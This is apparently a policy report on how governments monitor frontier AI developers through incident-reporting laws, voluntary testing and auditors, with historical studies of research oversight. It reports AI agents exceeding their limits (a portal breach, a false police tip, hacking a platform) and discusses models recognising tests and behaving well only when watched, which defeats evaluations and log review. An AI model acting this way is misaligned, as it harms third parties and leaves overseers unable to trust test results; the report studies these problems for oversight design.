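A law could bar agencies from using safety reports to plan weapons purchases or industrial subsidies, and could require that the reports be held by a body with no budget for either. This would work best for confidential details but would do little about published findings, because the same result can be both a warning and a recommendation. For example, a bank could use AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra to plan its defences, and a defence ministry could use it to choose a supplier.

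## Can governments see enough without requiring permission?

Whether monitoring is worth its burden depends on how much officials learn from it. By December 2026, governments' two main sources of information from inside AI companies were reports required by law and tests the companies allowed. Officials learned a good deal from these about what finished models could do, but much less about what went wrong while companies were building and using them.

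### What the law makes developers report

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting all later fine-tuning. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control.

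The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted nearly all these definitions. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets more specific duties for companies that sign it. Companies that don't sign can show compliance with the Act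 in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Incidents to report | Injury or death from compromised weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure; serious security breaches |
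| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Act: no undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
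| Internal deployment | Covered, with regular risk summaries | Covered, with regular risk summaries | Partly covered |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

The American definitions are narrow. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California. The European code would give the developer five days to report a serious breach of this kind, and ten days to report a death. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the other deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

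Europe's rules are weaker on internal deployment. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Signatories to the code commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, but a company that never sold a model in Europe could argue that it had nothing to report. Under both American laws, incident reports include whether the incident involved internal use. The risk summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer chooses in California but the regulator must agree to in New York.

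The fines in both states apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these laws impose no civil penalty if they don't.

New York's law comes closest to requiring permission. From 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and it must pay a share of the regulator's costs. But the regulator does not judge whether the company's research is safe. The statement identifies the company's offices, major owners and contacts, though the regulator could make it more demanding because it decides what else the statement must contain.

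Executive Order 14110, the basis of the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal, required companies to tell the federal government about their test results and about training runs they were planning or carrying out above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order was revoked in January 2025, and no American law now does the same. SB 53 does not make developers announce training runs, so California may learn of a model only when the developer publishes the transparency report due at release, unless an earlier summary of internal risks mentions it.

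### What companies show by agreement

AISI cannot demand access to a model, so it relies on developers' consent. It tests models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems. CAISI has similar agreements with the main American developers.

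Voluntary testing can reveal a danger before it causes an incident. AISI's tests showed that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-built network. The British government would not have learned this through any reporting law, because the model had not yet attacked a real network in the way AISI feared. AISI also published the result, so a testing body that relies on a company's goodwill does not always stay quiet about what it finds.

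But the developer decides which version to hand over and when, and it can stop cooperating. A government that wants to know how earlier versions behaved on the developer's own network depends on the developer's records and its willingness to share them.

### How governments learned of incidents in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

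In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

SB 53 probably did not require a report of either incident, although it was in force throughout and both companies have their headquarters in California. Neither incident is known to have caused death, injury or damage on the scale of a catastrophe. The only other possible ground for a report is deception, which counts only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Haiku's tip misled the police rather than Anthropic. Haiku models are also Anthropic's smallest, so this one may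 fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to California, Australia might not have heard about it. SB 53 allows state officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's regulator will have more freedom, since it may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion.

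Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in 2026, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). In one, a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee in California's lower house, could not tell whether the state law SB 53 had required companies to report any of these incidents. On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced the *ASSURE Act* (2026), a bill to overhaul the law.

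Her bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have covered the Medicare breach, in which no one is known to have been hurt. The bill would also make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents as a separate category, which would help more. But officials would receive many more reports of minor failures and would need enough staff to recognise the serious ones.

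Companies and members of the public can file reports with California through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. As of early December 2026, the office appears not to have published how many it has received. Journalists cannot request the reports. Legislators and the governor may see them, possibly in redacted form, as CalMatters (2025) noted. The office must produce anonymised annual summaries from 1 January 2027, and New York's regulator must do so from 2028.

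A low total in the first summary could mean that serious incidents were rare, that the definition excluded most of them, or that companies failed to notice or report them. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies told the Senate in September that companies had not been fully open about loss of control in unreleased models.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before making stricter rules, but says California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The summer's incidents support this concern. Much of what officials know about them comes from companies that chose to publish, and a company that published less would have looked safer.

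### A developer has to notice the incident first

Every reporting deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, which may be long after it happened. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 described the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", but the law gives companies 15 days from discovering it.

Suppose one of a company's agents causes a reportable incident and the company takes 60 days to notice. The state could hear of it as late as 75 days after the incident in California and 63 days after in New York. New York's deadline is 12 days shorter, but if the company noticed in 30 days instead of 60, both states would hear 30 days sooner.

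Under New York's law, a company cannot postpone the 72-hour deadline by putting off a decision on whether an event was an incident while its lawyers and engineers investigate. The 72 hours begin as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This would not have helped with the false police tip if Anthropic did not know for most of the two months that its model had sent the tip.

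Like the threat of lawsuits, a duty to report incidents can discourage a company from looking for them. A developer that reviews detailed logs of its agents' actions every day will have to report more incidents than a careless rival. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents and allowing the state to fine them if they don't follow their own descriptions. But each company writes its own description, so it could promise very little.

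Outsiders sometimes notice first, which is why both states accept reports from the public. But the victim of an AI system's mistake may not know that AI was involved. Police departments receive false tips from people too, and a tip marked as spam would not normally lead an officer to call an AI company.

Problems may also become harder to notice. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and charities about how people audit models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. They examine how all three could become less reliable as AI advances. AISI's summary of the research, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, notes that AI systems are taking on longer tasks with less human involvement. An agent that works alone for a week leaves investigators far more to read than one that answers a single question.

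### Models increasingly recognise tests

Officials might test how a model behaves before anything goes wrong, rather than depend on incident reports. This works less well if the model can tell that it is being tested. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

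If a model considers the possibility that it is being tested, that does not prove it changed its behaviour. It might have behaved well anyway, but the results would look much the same if it behaved well only because it suspected a test.

Suppose testers put a model through 1,000 scenarios, and it suspects a test in 960 of them. It always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. The testers would expect two failures, a rate of 0.2%. In ordinary work, where the model suspected nothing, it would fail 25 times as often. A developer could therefore mislead the government even by reporting the test result honestly and promptly.

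This problem affects capability tests less. A model that breaks into a simulated network must have the skill to do so, whatever it suspects about the test. A failure is less informative, because the model could have done badly on purpose. AISI's success in measuring cyberattack skills is therefore weak evidence that governments can measure whether a model will deceive its developers or escape their control.

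Testers can try to make scenarios more realistic, for instance by basing them on real tasks that people gave earlier models. They can also watch what models do in ordinary use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But ordinary use of the newest models takes place inside the companies, and a government can observe it only if the company allows access or the law requires the company to.

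### What inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers would add

An evaluator who works inside a company could look at unreleased models, read the logs of agents doing real work, and ask engineers about a failure the same day. Officials would no longer have to wait for the company to decide whether an event met a legal definition. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, by Washenko (2026), reports that the ASSURE Act would put independent auditors inside the largest developers and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. A White House accord with AI companies also includes auditors, and one of the bills before Congress would send government evaluators into companies.

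An evaluator with access to a company's logs may still miss serious misbehaviour. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks in a month and seriously misbehave in 50. An evaluator who read 1,000 randomly chosen logs would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the 50. To have a 95% chance, the evaluator would need to read about 58,000. In practice, evaluators would use software to pick out suspicious logs, and would depend on it to recognise misbehaviour. If the company supplied the software, evaluators might miss the same misbehaviour the company does.

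An auditor has the narrower job of checking whether a company's reports are complete and whether it follows its own framework. SB 53 lacks such a check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

California has begun to fill this gap. In September the governor signed laws to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety and to set standards for AI auditors, according to the preamble to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Two months later the state's Government Operations Agency recommended compulsory independent testing at every stage of training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting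 even stronger* (2026). It also recommended emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors, so California may add the power to stop development before it learns how much auditors can see without that power.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows but hasn't disclosed. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the whistleblower each month on the investigation. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An older California law protects an engineer on another team who reports a violation, but that engineer may have less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no rule. MultiState's *New York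 Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act left out whistleblower protection and outside audits, so New York will offer less than California.

A whistleblower cannot report an incident that nobody at the company has noticed. In the case of the false police tip, someone reading the model's logs in July would probably have helped more than any legal protection for whistleblowers. If a company had known about a breach for weeks and said nothing, protecting employees who speak up might have been enough to get it reported.

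### What would settle the question

Regulators could start by recording when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the government was told. A three-month delay could be due entirely to the developer not noticing the incident or entirely to it not reporting what it knew, and these problems call for different remedies. California's reporting form includes the date of the incident but is not required to include the date the company discovered it. The state could add the discovery date and publish typical delays without naming any company.

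These dates would still not cover incidents that nobody discovered. To estimate how many there are, independent testers could plant harmless incidents in a company's systems, with the agreement of a few senior managers, and count how many the staff find and report. Suppose the staff report 12 of 20 planted incidents, or 60%, and 30 real ones over the same period. If they find and report real incidents at the same rate, there were about 50, and the government never heard about 20 of them. The true number would be higher if real incidents were harder to find, as they might well be when a capable model is hiding them.

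Embedded evaluators would provide another check. If they started work at some companies a year before others, regulators could compare how many serious incidents came to light at each. A sharp rise wherever evaluators started would suggest that many incidents had been going unreported. If the numbers barely changed, governments might already be learning most of what can be known under current laws, although evaluators and companies could be missing the same things.

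The results would also show whether requiring permission would help governments see more. If companies are slow to notice incidents, a licensing authority would have the same problem, because applicants cannot disclose problems they have not noticed. It would also have to judge models by tests that the models may recognise as tests. Licensing has a clearer advantage if companies withhold dangers they know about, since losing permission to operate would cost them far more than a fine. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

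Governments could impose larger fines without requiring companies to seek permission, and Europe already can. Many companies will soon be reporting under the European, Californian and New York laws, so regulators could compare the reports they received about incidents covered by all three. If companies regularly told the European Commission things they left out of their American reports, larger fines might be enough to get the missing information. If they withheld the same information everywhere, and inspectors later found it in the companies' records, the argument for requiring permission would be much stronger.

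## What happened when governments watched research in other fields

Governments scrutinised research long before they took an interest in AI companies, and in several fields scholars later measured the effects. The cases here range from non-binding public criticism to orders that kept inventions secret. In most of them, governments also withheld money or required approval at some point, so a fall in research may reflect those restrictions rather than the monitoring. The most useful comparisons are between people whom officials only reviewed and those they restricted.

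### Scrutiny without new rules

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Four of them paid for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. That October, after a hearing at which members of Congress questioned ten grants, a committee employee sent NIH the wrong list. This list named more than 250 grants, and a conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. Republicans apologised and asked NIH to ignore it. NIH still reviewed every grant on the list and defended them all, and no researcher lost funding.

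For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed all 162 researchers involved, and 82 replied. Half of the respondents had since removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from their applications, often on the advice of NIH's own staff. About 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them, and 7% redesigned studies to be less contentious, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. Four changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who left the country and another who gave up academic research.

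The dropped studies were a chilling effect. The new wording was redirection towards secrecy, because the same research continued but was harder to find in NIH's public database. Kempner could not use the database to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen, because researchers had left out the words she would have searched for.

Her survey had no comparison group, and it asked people to remember decisions they had made two or three years earlier. The researchers who replied may also have been unusual. Three refused to take part for fear that someone would subpoena their answers, while eight were eager to speak out. But even if none of the 80 who didn't reply had dropped a study, the share who had would still be about 9%. Some of those studies might have ended anyway, and Kempner accepts that she cannot show that the controversy caused the changes. About one in ten said the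 controversy had made them more determined to finish and publicise their research, and all but eight of the 82 had already applied to NIH again.

Researchers had more to fear from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in 2018 to stop economic espionage. The initiative did not forbid anyone to work with colleagues in China, but it openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen, often for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions in federal grant applications. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, in January 2021. They dropped the case a year later, but his research group had already broken up.

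For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and 61% of all respondents had thought about leaving the country. Among the 445 who wanted to avoid federal grants, 66% feared that working with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. More of them, 84%, feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, which matters for any regime that relies on reports.

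These figures probably overstate the effect. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey was for a group that scientists had founded in response to Chen's arrest. Many of those who thought about leaving probably stayed. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on 2.3 million papers to trace scientists who had returned to China, and found that the numbers were already rising steadily before 2018. By 2018 they were three to five times their 2005–2010 level, and by 2021 they were five to six times that level in most fields. The initiative may have caused some of the later rise, but China was also offering returning scientists money and prestige, and hostility towards Asian Americans grew during the pandemic. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who ran a vision and learning laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, was one of those who left. He now leads an AI institute at Peking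 University.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) provides the missing comparison group. It compares 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. The two groups' records followed similar trends before 2019, the year after NIH began its own investigations of undisclosed foreign support. Afterwards, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer life science papers than expected from the comparison group's trend, and citations of their papers fell by about 10%.

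The 2% is much smaller than the 61% who told Xie and colleagues they had thought about leaving. The two studies cover different people, since most of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were not Asian. Even so, a prediction of lost research based on the survey would have been much too high, at least over the first three years.

Few of the scientists in Jia and colleagues' study could have been under investigation. NIH had disclosed cases involving 214 scientists by July 2021. Even if all of them had belonged to the affected group, they would have made up only 0.6% of it, too few to explain a 10% fall in citations. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations also did no worse than those elsewhere. Most of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and several had changed the direction of their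 research. They had not made up the loss by working with other countries. Scientists mostly moved to other topics and partners, and their work suffered somewhat.

There are two reasons for caution. Citations may have fallen because the papers were worse, or because other scientists avoided citing them. China's pandemic restrictions may also have disrupted joint work, although the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was steepest in fields that depended most on NIH money and Chinese partners. NIH later acknowledged harm. *Pandora's Box* quotes its director, Monica Bertagnolli, as saying that government actions had unintentionally created "a difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

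### Voluntary review and conditions on grants

The closest historical match to voluntary AI testing may be a scheme from the early 1980s that let cryptographers show papers to the National Security Agency (NSA) before publishing them. It followed several years of conflict. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that discussing cryptography at an international conference might break arms-export law. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend Professor Martin Hellman but was less sure about his students, so Hellman presented their papers for them. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew the order after protests.

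The NSA's director then asked for talks, and in 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended voluntary review. Authors could send the agency a manuscript, and the agency could ask them to change it or hold it back, but they remained free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Nobody appears to have measured the scheme's effect by comparing cryptography with a similar field. Public cryptography grew quickly in the years that followed, with a new annual conference from 1981 and an international association from 1982, so voluntary review did not stop its growth. But the field was young and its commercial uses were spreading, and it might have grown faster without the NSA's attention.

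In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it. The law did not require Xerox to comply, but the company did a lot of business with the government and agreed. A tenured professor could have refused more easily. The restriction failed because someone who had received a copy for review disagreed with it and passed the paper to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

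Genetic engineering had stricter rules, though at first they applied only to people who took federal money. In 1974 scientists agreed to pause some experiments, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how to resume them safely. NIH issued guidelines in 1976 on the advice of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and universities had to follow them to keep their NIH funding. The guidelines banned a few experiments and required approval for others, so for grant holders they were partly a licensing system. Private companies could follow the guidelines voluntarily.

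Some researchers found ways around the rules. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert was trying to make bacteria produce human insulin, which required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Unable to use one at home, the team flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, where the experiment failed because of contamination. The team's rival Genentech, a new California company, had the gene built chemically, a method the guidelines restricted much less, and succeeded that year. In 1980 Martin Cline, a professor in Los Angeles, tried an early form of gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He lost some of his federal funding as a result.

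These stories, in which work moved to another country or method, are the ones people remember. A laboratory that quietly chose an easier project would have left no such trace. There is also no good comparison group, because genetic engineering was unlike anything else in biology at the time. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as experience made the early fears look exaggerated, and the industry boomed. The rules may have delayed the industry by a year or two, or they may have helped it by calming a public that might otherwise have demanded a ban. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, had already halted some of the work for several months. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes the committee as still monitoring such experiments more than three decades after the original alarm.

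### Security rules for dangerous microbes

The United States regulates research on "select agents", a list of microbes and toxins that could serve as weapons. A 1996 law covered transfers of these agents between laboratories. After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress restricted access to the agents and greatly strengthened oversight, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. Laboratories must now register before holding the agents, and their staff need security clearance. This amounts to a licensing system, although much of the daily burden comes from keeping records.

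A team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University studied what happened to research on anthrax and Ebola. For comparison the team used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules did not cover. Research on the regulated microbes grew after 2002. More people published papers on them, newcomers joined the field, and more institutions worked together. But each paper cost far more. *Pathogen Security*, a later critique, gives the number of papers for every $1 million of research funding:

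| Microbe | Before the new rules | After | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The *Klebsiella* figures show that costs were rising even without the rules. If the regulated microbes would otherwise have followed the same trend, the extra rise was about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures may overstate the rules' effect, because the government spent heavily on biodefence after 2001. If annual funding for a microbe rises from $1 million to $10 million and the number of papers rises from 17 to 30, papers per million dollars fall from 17 to 3, although the field produces nearly twice as much. Some of the money may also have paid for buildings, or for projects that had yet to produce papers. The critique concludes that the rules alone cannot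 account for the higher cost.

Researchers told Casman that paperwork required by biosecurity laws had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was being spent on guards, cameras and walls, according to Bob Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. They had to record the exact volume of a sample even when they moved drops of it between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an army institute, said that in 1998 she had waited about a month for clearance to enter its highest-security laboratory. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to start training in a less secure one. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection.

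The rules seem to have affected some work that they barely covered. American anthrax researchers collaborated less with foreign colleagues on projects that did not use live, virulent bacteria. Foreign collaboration on Ebola grew, so the rules did not simply cut American laboratories off from the world. Researchers who had published on the regulated microbes also left the field at a higher rate than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Some of them may have been afraid. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. A federal investigation followed, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison, mostly on financial charges unrelated to the vials. His case might well have made other researchers hesitate to report missing vials.

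The rules also have gaps because they depend on a list. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that for viruses they cover only whole genomes, so work with a shorter but still dangerous piece of genetic material may fall outside them. Thresholds based on training compute have a similar weakness.

### Limits on stem-cell funding

Better measurements exist for stem-cell research, but they cover the effects of a funding restriction rather than of monitoring. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells only from lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to create new lines. This was the first federal money for such work, but the previous administration had led scientists to expect more generous terms.

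*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimates how much American research there would have been without the policy. It counts the later papers by American and by foreign scientists that cited 16 important early papers on embryonic stem cells. It does the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Americans had pioneered both fields in 1998, and the policy did not affect RNA interference.

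Suppose that for every 100 foreign papers on stem cells there were 100 American ones before the policy and 54 after it, and that in RNA interference the American figure fell from 100 to 90, perhaps because science was growing faster in other countries. Without the policy, we would expect American stem-cell research to have fallen to 90 as well, and 54 is 40% below that. Furman and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that American stem-cell research was 35–40% below its expected level on average.

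American research fell short of its expected level by 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007, and by 2007 it was statistically indistinguishable from that level. Bush's policy had not changed, so scientists must have found ways to work under it.

The richest universities led the recovery. Over the whole period, the shortfall averaged 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other institutions. The top universities recovered almost fully after 2003, while the others still had not by 2007. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. It kept this research physically separate from anything the federal government paid for. Other scientists found foreign partners. Papers by Americans with foreign co-authors fell only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell further. State money arrived too late to start the recovery,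 since the first state to award any, New Jersey, did so in December 2005.

The fall in 2001 is harder to explain. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper, so most of that year's papers came from work that began before the August announcement. They suggest that uncertainty caused the fall. Bush had won a disputed election in December 2000, and his administration had frozen applications for stem-cell grants while it reviewed the policy. If they are right, much of the early damage came from researchers not knowing what the rule would be. But the fall may also have had a cause unrelated to policy.

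The method has other limits. Some work may have moved abroad, so a 40% shortfall relative to foreign research does not mean that 40% of the world's work disappeared. Counting citations also misses scientists who left for an unrelated subject. Furman and colleagues also compared embryonic stem-cell research with research on adult or animal stem cells, and found a clear American shortfall only in 2002–2003. One likely reason is that scientists could easily switch between the two. Such switching is a form of redirection, and it would make the comparison unreliable.

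### Secrecy orders on inventions

The strongest measure was a wartime power to make inventions secret. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant not to disclose an invention, and withhold the patent for as long as officials thought necessary. Inventors could offer the invention to the government but could not appeal. Anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one application in 25. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

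*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares firms' patenting before and after the Second World War. Every firm in the main comparison had received at least one secrecy order. Firms whose wartime patent applications in a field were all made secret were about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than firms with almost none made secret, after allowing for their pre-war patenting. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s.

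Small firms suffered most, with a gap of 67 points in 1946–1950 among those with fewer than 20 pre-war patents. Firms with wartime research contracts from the government showed no clear fall. Some firms moved to other fields, but others stopped patenting altogether, especially small ones and those that had worked in only one field.

A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing and keeping its inventions as trade secrets. Gross thinks this is unlikely to explain the result, because large firms, which are usually better placed to rely on trade secrets, changed less than small ones. The orders also covered unusually important inventions, so firms that received many of them may have differed from other firms in ways the comparison did not account for.

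Secrecy also held back other inventors. Secret patents filed early in the war stayed hidden for years, while those filed near its end stayed hidden for only months. Excluding government research contractors, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent. The gap arose mainly in inventions from three to four years after the original, and then faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up work for a few years without causing the inventions to be permanently forgotten. It also kept the inventions from spreading, as intended. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended in 1945.

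Government reviewers examined about 19,000 patent applications and decided not to make them secret. Gross had data on 13,131 of these that became patents. They did not suffer the delays that secret patents did, and there was no sign that review had reduced later citations. This result matters most for monitoring because, of all these cases, it comes closest to a clean test of review without restriction.

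The office sent a letter to inventors who received a secrecy order, but Gross describes no such letter to those whose applications reviewers had cleared. Many of them may never have known about the review, so this case doesn't test how people behave when they know someone is watching. An official who quickly reads a document that a company has already submitted may place almost no burden on the company, but one who asks for new documents, interviews staff or threatens penalties could have a very different effect.

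### Does compulsion or fear do more damage?

Research should fall more as restrictions tighten if compulsion matters most, but some of the largest effects should appear under light rules with frightening penalties if personal risk matters more.

| Case | Limits on the work | What researchers risked | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism of NIH grants | None | Future grants | 17% of respondents dropped studies |
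| Investigations of ties to China | None on the research, but foreign support had to be declared | Grants, jobs, prosecution | 2% fewer papers, 10% fewer citations |
| NSA review of cryptography | None, if authors declined a request | Unclear liability under export law | No good estimate |
| Genetic engineering guidelines | Bans and approvals for grant holders | Federal grants | No good estimate |
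| Select-agent rules | Registration, clearance, detailed records | Prosecution | More papers, at a higher cost each |
| Stem-cell policy | No federal money for new cell lines | Federal grants | 35–40% shortfall, with recovery by 2007 |
| Secrecy orders | No disclosure and no patent | Prison, fines, loss of the patent | Across all firms, about 27 points less likely to patent in the field in 1946–1950 |

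The largest measured declines in research came from restrictions on the work itself, but the figures measure different things, so no one can rank the cases precisely. Kempner's 17%, for example, counts a survey respondent who drops one study out of five the same as one who drops all five. Select-agent research even grew under some of the strictest rules, because the government was paying for much more of it.

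Comparisons within a single case are more reliable. Gross found that secrecy orders did lasting harm to some firms but detected no harm from review by the same officials, which supports the view that compulsion matters. The NIH investigations suggest otherwise. They affected thousands of scientists who had not been accused of anything, at universities with no known cases, even though no rule required the scientists to stop. Fear can affect many more people than a restriction, even if it harms each of them less.

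Scientists often feared making a mistake in the paperwork. Even a scientist who knows that a collaboration is legal can worry about filling in a form wrongly, particularly after prosecutors have charged a colleague over a form. This risk is easier to reduce than compulsion. An agency can publish clear instructions, let people correct honest errors, and reserve criminal charges for deliberate lies. It can also settle its rules quickly, since the stem-cell results suggest that uncertainty about a rule may do as much damage as the rule itself.

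Researchers' ability to avoid a restriction also mattered, perhaps more than compulsion or fear. Rich universities replaced federal money with donations. Large firms and government contractors fared better than small firms under the secrecy orders. Genentech could afford to build a gene from scratch. Scientists who relied on NIH had fewer choices, which may be why so many of them reworded their proposals and applied again. Work tended to move when researchers had money or partners elsewhere, and was more likely to stop when they had neither.

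### Which cases resemble AI companies?

The studies of individual scientists are a poor guide to how frontier developers would behave. A professor whose salary and laboratory depend on one public funder has good reason to avoid annoying it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raise most of their money from investors and customers, and they can hire lawyers to check their reports. If one of them dropped a promising line of AI research because a congressman had criticised it, a rival might pick it up within months. The stem-cell shortfall is also a poor guide, because governments do not pay for most frontier AI research and cannot stop it by withdrawing grants. The later recovery is more relevant because it shows how well-funded researchers respond to a restriction they disagree with.

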